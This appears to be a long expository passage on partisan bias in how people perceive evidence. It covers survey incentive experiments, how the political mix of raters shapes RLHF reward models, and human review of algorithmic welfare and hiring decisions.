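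In a poll taken from January 16 to 19, YouGov (2026) asked about facts as well as verdicts. Among Republicans, 67% said that Good's car had made contact with an ICE agent, compared with 13% of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say that she had been trying to run an agent over (53% to 3%) and that an agent had been injured (54% to 4%). These gaps were far wider than those between worldview groups in the Georgia police-chase study.

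All three explanations fit these numbers. Republicans might have perceived contact in footage where the car and the agent were very close. They might have inferred it because the president had announced it and they trusted him. Or they might not have known and said yes to back the agent. Equal viewing rates also don't show that the parties had the same evidence, because "a video" could have been the distant clip Trump posted or the closer one that circulated later that day.

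### An experiment on watching the videos

Before its poll questions about the shooting, YouGov asked a randomly selected half of participants whether they would watch two brief videos of it. 90% of them agreed, including 93% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats. The table compares people who were shown the videos with people who were not offered them. The last column makes the same comparison among people who had seen footage before the survey. YouGov reported those results only for Democrats and Republicans.

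| Group and answer | Not offered | Shown | Change in points | Change among earlier viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: Good did not follow orders | 27% | 47% | +20 | +12 |
| Independents: Good did not follow orders | 45% | 65% | +20 | |
| Republicans: Good did not threaten agents | 9% | 24% | +15 | +18 |
| Independents: Good did not threaten agents | 46% | 60% | +14 | |
| Republicans: she was not trying to run an agent over | 14% | 23% | +9 | +11 |
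| Independents: she was not trying to run an agent over | 49% | 61% | +12 | |
| Republicans: the shooting was not justified | 16% | 24% | +8 | +13 |
| Independents: the shooting was not justified | 53% | 64% | +11 | |

Democrats and Republicans who watched the evidence were more likely than those who didn't to give answers that were awkward for their own party, and the differences were about as large as among independents. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of motivated perception, in which people see only what suits them. It doesn't fit pure cheerleading well either, although some people may find it harder to give a false answer right after watching the evidence.

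Democrats and Republicans who watched the videos still disagreed, though YouGov describes the gaps between them as slightly smaller than among people who did not watch. The gap between Republicans and independents hardly changed. On whether the shooting was unjustified, that gap was 37 points without the videos and 40 points with them.

The comparison may be biased because everyone shown the videos had agreed to watch, while the people who never got the offer include some who would have refused. If refusers were unusually partisan, the videos would appear to change more minds than they did. YouGov acknowledged this and partly checked for it by looking only at people who had already seen footage, because 95% of them agreed to watch again, compared with 76% of the others. Among those earlier viewers, the change for Democrats was 12 points instead of 20, while the changes for Republicans were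 larger.

Refusals to watch can't explain the differences on their own, even in the worst case. If none of the Republicans who refused would have called the shooting unjustified, the 24% among the 93% who watched would be about 22% of all Republicans offered the footage, still above 16%. For Democrats on whether Good followed orders, the same assumption gives 42% against 27%. Refusals also can't explain most of the drop from 20 points to 12 among Democrats who had seen footage before. Those Democrats may have had less to learn from a second viewing.

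Chance is a bigger worry. YouGov's article gives no subgroup sizes or margins of error. If, for illustration, each half included 250 Republicans, the 8-point difference on justification would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true difference could be tiny. The 15- and 20-point differences would be much less likely to be due to chance.

Most of the participants had already seen video of the shooting, since 73% of Americans in the poll said they had. The videos still made a difference, which suggests that some of the partisan gap had come from people forgetting what they saw, hearing commentary since, or having seen a different clip.

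### Paying people for correct answers

The most common way to test for cheerleading is to pay for accuracy. Some people who give a false answer for the pleasure of supporting their party might give the correct one for even a dollar. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid participants small sums for correct answers to politically loaded factual questions, and also for admitting that they didn't know. Without the second payment, someone with no idea of the answer would lose nothing by guessing in their party's favor. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gulf in beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

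*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two national surveys from George W. Bush's presidency, one of 618 people in 2004 and one of 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions on topics like the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas, with a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers. A randomly chosen group earned $1 per correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second.

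Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of answers with errors that favored the respondent's own party, minus the share with errors that favored the other party. Understating unemployment under Bush, for example, was an error in the Republicans' favor. Without payment, 39.6% of answers had errors that favored the respondent's party and 28.1% had errors that favored the other party, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points, mostly because people got more answers right. The drop of 5.4 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about 10 points.

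Another group in the 2008 survey got no money but saw a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was "really important" to the research. Bias was 9.9 points in the group with no incentive, 3.8 in the paid group and 3.4 in the group that saw the message. The result fits with people having treated factual questions as requests for their opinion until they were told otherwise. It fits less well with people having lied because it lost them no money, since payment should then have reduced bias more than the message did.

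Half of the people in the 2008 survey saw President Bush's name in every question. Their answers were somewhat more partisan than the other half's, and the incentives had roughly half as much effect on them, but both differences could have been due to chance. If the pattern is real, an identity cue can undo part of the benefit of asking people to be accurate.

Without incentives, the people who knew most about politics were the most biased, much as in the research on science beliefs, but this relationship disappeared when incentives were offered. Some of the polarization among knowledgeable people may therefore come from knowing which answer helps their party rather than from being better at fooling themselves.

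The clearest sign that some people knowingly give false answers comes from a test run after Trump's 2017 inauguration. Researchers showed people photographs of his crowd and of the plainly larger crowd at one of Barack Obama's inaugurations, and asked which had more people in it. Most Republicans answered correctly, but about 15% chose the smaller crowd, against 4% of Democrats. PsyPost reports on a replication that also linked such answers to party allegiance, but it recruited mainly Republicans, so it could not show whether Democrats would do the same when the facts embarrassed their side.

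### Later replications and disputes

Later payment experiments give mixed evidence on how much of the partisan gap is cheerleading. In July 2020, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) offered some people $0.25 and others $1.00 per correct answer to questions about COVID-19 and other topics. The larger payment did not clearly narrow the gap more than the smaller one. Rholes and Wabitsch note that in an earlier experiment on subjects such as climate change and firearm sales, Peterson and Iyengar had found that payment reduced the gap by a third.

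Rholes and Wabitsch asked Americans to forecast inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election. Some participants received a flat fee, while others could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast was accurate. Under the flat fee, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% in September 2024 to 11.62% in March 2025, after Trump had taken office, and Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Offering payment for accuracy shrank the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch concluded that most of the disagreement did not reflect what participants really expected.

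Weeks later, the political scientist Matthew Graham ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham asked more than 2,800 adults to predict unreleased figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered some of them $2 for a correct number. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Paid participants tried harder, spending longer on the questions and more often leaving the survey page, apparently to look things up. But their written reasoning was no less partisan, and Graham concluded that the gap between the parties was mostly genuine.

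Both teams recruited through the same online platform and asked about the future, so participants could not have looked up the answers. The questions may explain part of the conflict. One group's average inflation forecast of 11.62% suggests that some people typed wild numbers. A reward for accuracy could discourage such answers without changing anyone's view of the economy, though neither study tested this. Graham told PsyPost that about 40% of earlier published estimates had found no effect of this kind, so failed attempts to reduce the gap are common.

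Reducing bias in one answer can also increase it in another. Khanna and Sood found that people showed little partisan bias in recalling data they had learned. But when the researchers paid them to report unwelcome facts faithfully, their judgments of whether the data were credible became more biased. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's log might concede that it shows the agent asking permission, then argue that the log is incomplete. This possibility matters for interpreting the experiments, discussed later, on accuracy incentives for people who review AI decisions.

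Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that there is only limited evidence of insincere answers on the most divisive matters. They also dispute the view that insincere answers are good news for democracy because people privately know better. A person who says an election was stolen without quite believing it may still act on the loyalty that prompted the answer. Similarly, if an official reviewing an incident knowingly files a false finding to protect a favored company, the finding has consequences whatever the official privately thinks.

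In their more cautious review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), Bullock and Lenz argue that partisan answers often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that it is hard to tell whether people are misreporting a belief or making one up on the spot. None of the payment studies above settles that question, and apart from the crowd photographs, none of these tests showed people a visual record. The tests are good evidence that a survey can exaggerate disagreement, but they don't measure how much a video study such as "They Saw a Protest" exaggerates it.

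### When disagreement is reasonable

The case for priors doesn't need anyone to be insincere or biased. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people watch a video in which a protester's arm swings out and a pedestrian stumbles. They agree that the footage is twice as likely to look this way if the protester pushed the pedestrian as if the pedestrian tripped. Viewer A thinks such protesters are usually peaceful and starts with a 20% chance of a push, or odds of 1 to 4. The footage doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Viewer B has seen these protesters shove people before and starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The same footage raises B's odds to 6 to 2, or 75%.

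| | Before watching | After unclear footage (2 times likelier) | After clear footage (50 times likelier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 20% | 33% | 93% |
| Viewer B | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Gap in points | 40 | 42 | 6 |

Both viewers give the unclear footage the same weight, and both become more confident that there was a push, but the gap between them grows slightly. If a researcher then asks for a yes or no, A says no and B says yes. It would look as if they had seen different events, even though they agree on how strongly the footage supports a push.

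The YouGov results roughly fit this pattern. Republicans and independents gave different answers without the videos, and the videos were associated with similar changes in both groups, so the gap between them stayed about the same. This doesn't prove that anyone was reasoning well, because the results are percentages of a group rather than any one person's degree of belief. A mixture of stubborn and open-minded people could produce the same totals.

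Cue-swap designs address only part of the argument from priors. The reversal in "They Saw a Protest" rules out a fixed belief that protesters in general are rowdy, but participants could still have expected some protesters to be rowdier than others.

A stronger test would control for people's prior expectations. Researchers can measure these before anyone watches, or create groups that have no history, as Granot and colleagues did with their staged fight. Other experimenters have randomly assigned people to argue for one side of a question and found that their beliefs shifted toward that side. Prior beliefs can't explain the shift, because the sides were assigned at random. These experiments strongly suggest that motivation can bias judgment, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains in any particular political case.

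Defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation also point out that partisan errors tend to favor the person's own party, whereas plain confusion would produce errors in both directions. One reply is that people absorb the errors from news sources they trust, and those sources favor the party. But this doesn't explain why people trust those sources, and an experiment that begins with viewers' existing beliefs can't show where the beliefs came from.

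The clarity of the record is a more practical test. In the table above, clear footage nearly closes the gap, and evidence a thousand times more likely under one account than the other would reduce it to less than half a point. Different priors would therefore poorly explain a large disagreement over something an agent log plainly shows.

Reasonable priors can still be inappropriate in a review. A reviewer who expects the worst of a company's agents because of their past record may be right more often than not. But if two companies' agents take identical steps and the reviewer finds only one in violation, the reviewer has judged the company rather than the action. That may be acceptable for estimating risk, but it is much harder to defend when deciding whether a particular agent broke a rule.

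## Studies of the people whose ratings train AI models

Bias in training ratings has a wider effect than an incident reviewer's bias toward their own side, which distorts the judgment of one case. Developers combine thousands of ratings into a reward model, which influences how an AI system behaves for everyone who uses it. If most raters belong to one group, the system can end up with that group's preferences even if every rater answers honestly.

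Research on how raters' group identity affects their judgments has mainly used text, some written by people and some generated by chatbots. No study in this section had people rate the actions of an AI agent.

### From ratings to a reward model

A developer usually begins with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answers that raters chose. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

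The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as follows, where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores:

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, so only the difference between them matters. Solving for that difference gives:

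r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If many people rated the same pair, the score difference would settle at the value where the formula's probability for answer 1 matches the share of raters who preferred it. In practice, a pair may get only a few ratings, and the reward model has to generalize from similar pairs.

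The formula has no term for the rater's identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer answer 1. If group A makes up 70% of the raters, the share preferring answer 1 is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.65, and the score difference is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The table repeats the calculation for other mixes of raters.

| Group A's share of raters | Share preferring answer 1 | Score difference |
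|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |

The reward model's learned preference reverses between the first row and the last, even though nobody changes their mind. The learned preference doesn't represent either group well in any row. Group A alone would produce a difference of +1.39, and group B alone −0.85.

The last step of training can magnify a small difference between two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂. In the standard version, a setting called β limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, successful training multiplies the odds of answer 1 by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β at 0.1, a score difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the model would give answer 1 about 88% of the time, although only 55% of raters preferred it. With a difference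 of −0.20, it would give answer 1 about 12% of the time.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimization. It uses the same formula, so the mix of raters matters in the same way.

### Which datasets record who the raters are

The invented example assumes that groups prefer different answers. To test this, researchers need datasets that link each person's ratings to information about that person, and few exist. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics as well as where they came from.

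DICES, one of the best-known rating datasets, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Its great strength is how many people judged each conversation. In the smaller part, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations. *SimBench* (2025) describes the larger part, in which 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with about 72 responses per question. But the background details that researchers use from DICES, such as age, gender, race and education, don't include politics, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats see the same reply differently.

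In PRISM, about 1,300 people from many countries rated chatbot answers in conversations they had started themselves. No two people judged the same conversation, so if older participants gave lower ratings, they might have been stricter or they might have asked harder questions.

Some other datasets do record raters' politics, but only two of the four analyzed in *Who and What?* (2026) include it. Much of the evidence about political groups therefore comes from a small number of studies, and the most detailed of these used text written by people. Ratings of such text are usually used to train filters that flag offensive posts rather than the reward models behind chatbots.

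### Political differences over human-written text

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 social media posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

More conservative raters tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.44). So did raters who scored higher on a survey scale of racist beliefs, and that correlation was stronger (−0.57). Raters' race mattered less. Black raters found the posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. Conservative raters rated the posts in African American English as more toxic than liberal raters did, so they weren't simply more lenient.

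Squaring the correlation of −0.44 suggests that politics accounted for about 19% of the variation in raters' average scores for the anti-Black posts. That is a lot for a single survey question, but the study's design favored a large figure. Sap and colleagues picked posts likely to divide people, and they averaged each person's scores over five posts, which cancels some of the random variation in single ratings.

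Their second study was closer to an ordinary dataset, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Some attitude scales still predicted ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning did not clearly predict them. The smaller sample would have made a modest political effect harder to detect.

For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) built the VOICED dataset to study politics more directly. They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news videos and asked 753 people whether each was offensive. In a pilot without quotas, 66% of the raters were Democrats and 23% Republicans. They then required at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents for every comment. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the groups' majority answers.

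| Groups compared | General comments | Comments mentioning abortion | Comments mentioning guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The abortion results seem to reflect party differences. Republicans and Independents agreed almost as well as they did on general comments, while Democrats agreed with neither group beyond chance. The gun results are harder to explain by party, because no two groups agreed beyond chance. Party loyalty might well separate Republicans from Democrats, but Independents would then probably have agreed at least partly with one of them. Wide variation within each group could also produce kappas near zero, because the majority rating of six or seven people would then depend partly on chance. Distinguishing between these explanations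 would require knowing how well members of the same party agreed about guns.

Weerasooriya and colleagues also had raters predict what the other groups would find offensive. On abortion, Republicans and Independents made similar predictions about Democrats (kappa of 0.57), but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats found offensive (kappas of −0.05 and 0.00). If a developer's raters agree about what an absent group would object to, their agreement may therefore reflect only a shared stereotype.

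### Ratings of AI-generated answers

Political differences look smaller in a more recent study of chatbot answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. A chatbot without safety filters answered gender-related prompts, and each person rated five of its answers on five qualities.

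Conservatives and liberals differed significantly on two of the five ratings. Conservatives rated the answers as about 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in odds rather than in points on the scale. The two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. The toxicity result is notable because the prompts were about gender, a subject on which the groups disagree.

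Ali and colleagues then trained copies of several language models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's behavior, although the gap is modest and the researchers had chosen a quality on which the two groups were already known to differ. The scores also came from another AI model, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time in an earlier check.

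People from different parties sometimes agree about the political slant of AI text. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measured only how people perceived the answers.

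Yang had seven finished, publicly available reward models score every possible answer to a set of opinion-poll questions, then compared the pattern of scores with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

The overall match depended more on the reward model than on the group. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.83 between their rankings of political parties.

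People from the American South and people with less formal education matched the reward models best. This would be unexpected if reward models simply copied a mostly Democratic crowd like the one in the VOICED pilot. Yang did not trace the rankings back to individual raters, though, and a reward model may inherit opinions from the language model it was built on. Scoring poll answers is also an unusual use of a model meant for comparing chatbot replies.

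### How much a demographic label predicts

Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters, and part of the dispute is about which quantity to measure. Saakyan and colleagues analyzed their eight datasets with a model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + the rater's general strictness + the item's general severity + whatever is left over

They then added raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. This improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets but reduced the unexplained variation in strictness by only about 5% on average. Grouping raters by the cultural values of their country reduced it by about the same amount.

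This result is weaker evidence against demographic labels than it seems, because strictness is an average over all items, and differences in opposite directions on different topics cancel out. Conservatives in Sap and colleagues' study were more lenient on one kind of post and harsher on another, and a measure of general strictness could miss both effects. Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that roughly 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters from one cultural background would probably find them unsafe while a pool that ignored culture would pass them.

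*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines tweets that people labeled as sexist or not. It attributes 92% of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and random error together. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white rater.

Both figures can be right because a change in odds shifts the probability most in borderline cases. If a white rater has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, multiplying the odds by 5.5 gives a Black rater an 85% chance. If the white rater's chance is 0.1%, the Black rater's is still about 0.5%. In a dataset full of obvious cases, even a large group difference in odds will explain little of the variation in ratings.

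Xu and Jurgens (2026) review research on rater disagreement in *Beyond Consensus* and conclude that raters' identity has more effect on socially charged tasks, such as judging toxicity, than on tasks such as rating how similar two words are. Safety ratings do not always fit this pattern. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets and reports the weakest demographic signal in the DICES safety ratings.

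*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that demographic groups differed on particular topics when rating AI-generated images. For example, Black raters agreed more closely than other groups with trained policy raters about images showing bias. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of personal experience.

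Group membership can change which answer wins even when it only weakly predicts individual ratings. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer answer 1. In an evenly mixed pool, group membership explains only 1% of the variation in choices. But a pool that is 70% A favors answer 1 by 52% to 48%, and a pool that is 30% A favors answer 2 by the same margin. The small percentages should therefore reassure developers about clear-cut items, but much less about close ones.

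### Why a group average does not describe one person

In that last example, someone who guessed each rater's choice from their group would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Even with the much larger gap in the first example, one in five members of group A prefers the answer that most of the group rejects. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a fact about a group as a fact about each member.

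Raters within the same political group often disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. It was 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Republicans were the least consistent with one another and Independents the most. If a developer adds one conservative to a panel, that person's judgment may therefore be unlike that of most conservatives.

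Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters were inconsistent with their own answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of the apparent disagreement between two people would therefore also appear if one person rated everything twice.

A person's earlier ratings usually predict their later ones better than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested whether language models could learn to predict how individuals would rate texts. The models did reasonably well when they had examples of a person's previous ratings, but what they learned from age, gender and similar attributes did not carry over to new people.

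A fixed identity label may predict a person's ratings poorly because different parts of their identity matter at different moments. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and note which aspects of their background felt relevant. Those aspects changed from text to text. The study suggests this explanation but can't show what caused the ratings, because it had few participants and relied on their own accounts of their judgments.

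### Disagreement over values and over what a text says

As with the voter list, a reliable difference between groups may reflect their values rather than a mistake. VOICED asked people what offended them, so when Democrats and Republicans gave different answers, neither group was wrong about a fact. A developer may want to keep that disagreement, because averaging the scores would hide it from anyone deciding how the system should behave.

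*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes differences in values from two other sources of disagreement. Raters sometimes misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's question when the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. The rules can also be ambiguous. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a reply may quote a slur to explain it. Better training would help with misunderstandings and clearer rules with ambiguity, but neither would remove a difference in values.

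Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each rater to find out which rules raters apply in practice. Software first marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text. The model then learns which concepts lead that rater to call a text unsafe. The researchers report that, on the DICES data, demographic groups differed systematically in what they prioritized.

Their method has an important limit for studying perceived facts, because the software marks the same concepts for every rater and the models therefore treat all raters as having noticed the same things. A rater who overlooked a threat would look the same as one who saw it but thought it harmless.

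*Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing what people think a text says. The researchers gave 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States short sentences about political parties and asked whether each party supported a policy, opposed it or had taken no position. Some participants read specific sentences, such as one saying that Democrats wanted a tax on carbon emissions, while others read vague ones, such as one saying that carbon policy should be "implemented differently". The researchers also randomly replaced the party's name with "X" for some participants.

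Almost everyone understood the specific sentences. The distance between a participant's politics and the party's made no meaningful difference to accuracy in either country. Several other measures of politics in the American data also showed no evidence of ideological bias.

The vague sentences misled people of all political leanings. The sentences stated no position when read strictly, but about 85% of participants inferred one when they could see the party's name. Hiding the name reduced this only to 80%, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Political distance had small effects on how people read the vague sentences, and these effects varied between the two countries and with the definition of a correct answer. The article's abstract states that ideology can "interfere" with such judgments, which is a strong claim given these weak and inconsistent results.

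Inferring a position was sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows the Democrats' record on climate policy might correctly guess what they meant by a different carbon policy, but would be wrong to think the sentence stated it. The same use of prior knowledge makes disputed videos hard to interpret. However, the political effect here was far smaller than in "They Saw a Protest", perhaps because participants were not deciding whether anyone had done something wrong.

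Ratings of agent logs can mix disagreement about what an agent did with disagreement about whether it acted well. Van der Velden and colleagues' results give some reason to expect people of different politics to agree on whether the voter-list agent asked before deleting entries, even if they disagree on whether it should have. If the rating form has a single box for good behavior, a rater who missed the deletion and a rater who saw it and approved will both tick the box. The reward model is then trained on two identical ratings, and the developer can't tell which one was a mistake.

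## Experiments in which people approve or reject AI decisions

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve or reject an AI system's decision. An approval takes effect immediately, unlike a rating, which may influence a model months later. Governments rely on this review for sensitive decisions, assuming that the person will catch more mistakes than they add.

Researchers have tested that assumption with decisions about welfare payments, teachers' contracts and other matters, sometimes varying a detail that links the decision to a political or ethnic group. In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave a single recommendation, score or answer. None of the experiments involved reviewing an agent log.

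### Welfare decisions about locals and immigrants

*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* (Dores Cruz, Starke and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 5,798 people made 20 decisions each, for a total of 115,960. In a task modeled on real welfare systems, an algorithm made recommendations about financial support for locals and immigrants, and participants made the final decisions. Some of the recommendations were systematically biased.

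The participants did not reliably correct the algorithm's mistakes and sometimes made them worse. Their political preferences affected which kinds of mistakes they made, with Democrats and Republicans each showing a distinct bias. The published abstracts don't specify which party favored which applicants, or by how much. A natural guess is that Republicans favored locals and Democrats favored immigrants, but the abstracts are also consistent with one party's bias being much larger than the other's.

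These experiments are better evidence of whether people approve an AI's decisions than of how they perceive the facts. Rejecting a correct recommendation would count as an error whether the reviewer misread the applicant's details or read them correctly and decided that locals should come first.

Dores Cruz and colleagues also tried to reduce reviewers' errors by rewarding accuracy and clarifying the instructions, and their two abstracts describe the results differently. The first, in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a meeting program, reports "only modest improvements, primarily among Democrats", and error rates that were "not lower" than the algorithm's. The later preprint's abstract says only that the remedies reduced reviewers' error rates, which remained higher than the algorithm's.

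The two accounts are compatible, since a modest improvement is still a reduction. But if these remedies mainly help Democrats improve, Republicans' errors will make up a larger share of those that remain. Overall accuracy could then rise while the decisions tilt further toward one party's preferences.

It is also unclear why the remedies helped. Paying for accuracy, which narrowed partisan gaps in some surveys of factual beliefs, could make people try harder or stop knowingly acting on a preference. Clearer instructions could help people who had misunderstood the rule or replaced it with their own. Neither abstract gives separate results for the two remedies.

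### How a reviewer can do worse than the algorithm

A person with the power to correct mistakes can still raise the error rate. For yes-or-no decisions, the final error rate is:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. The table uses invented numbers for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time.

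| Reviewer | Wrong decisions reversed | Correct decisions reversed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Careful | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Hasty | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The hasty reviewer catches as many mistakes as the careful one but does more harm than good, because the algorithm makes nine correct decisions for every wrong one. If 30% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would be useful, lowering the error rate to 22%.

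Political bias can enter through either c or f. One hasty reviewer might wrongly reject only immigrants and another only locals. If both had an error rate of 14%, an agency that tracked only overall accuracy would see no difference between them.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from a field experiment in child protection, where teams of workers decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families in a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, of the risk that a child would later go into foster care. Access to the score reduced children's later hospitalizations for conditions associated with maltreatment, without increasing the number of investigations. Disparities between groups of children did not widen and may have narrowed.

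This is consistent with the welfare experiments because the comparisons differ. The child-protection study compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not, while Dores Cruz and colleagues compared reviewers' performance with that of the algorithm alone. People can do better with an algorithm than without one and still do worse than the algorithm alone. The child-protection workers also had training, worked in teams and could use their regular sources of information alongside the score.

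### Advice that fits a stereotype

Dores Cruz and colleagues compared reviewers from different parties. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) instead varied the apparent ethnicity of the person affected to test for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group.

Participants in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

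The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who followed the score had to discount a warning that it might be wrong. In the first study, which involved 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants' score. Most participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. These results are evidence, at least in this task, against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite contrary information.

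The second study also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher, who had either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% followed the low score when she had a Dutch surname and 12.3% when her surname was El Amrani.

The researchers repeated the test with civil servants in February 2021, and the result reversed. Among 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, 8.3% followed the score against the teacher with a Dutch surname, and 5.0% followed it against the teacher named El Amrani. The table separates the results by the source of the score.

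| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 |
| Citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 |

The evidence of selective adherence among citizens is fairly weak. The overall difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by having predicted the direction of the difference. Nearly all of the difference came from people who believed that consultants, rather than an algorithm, had produced the score. This contrast between consultants and the algorithm could be due to chance, but the study gives little support to the idea that an algorithm's apparent neutrality makes people feel free to discriminate.

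Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' reversal to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families of foreign descent. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

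The scandal probably explains part of the result. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%), and this difference was smaller among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. But the study changed the participants' occupation as well as the date, so it can't separate the effects of the scandal from those of working in government. Some civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair because they answered through a panel run by a government-owned research program.

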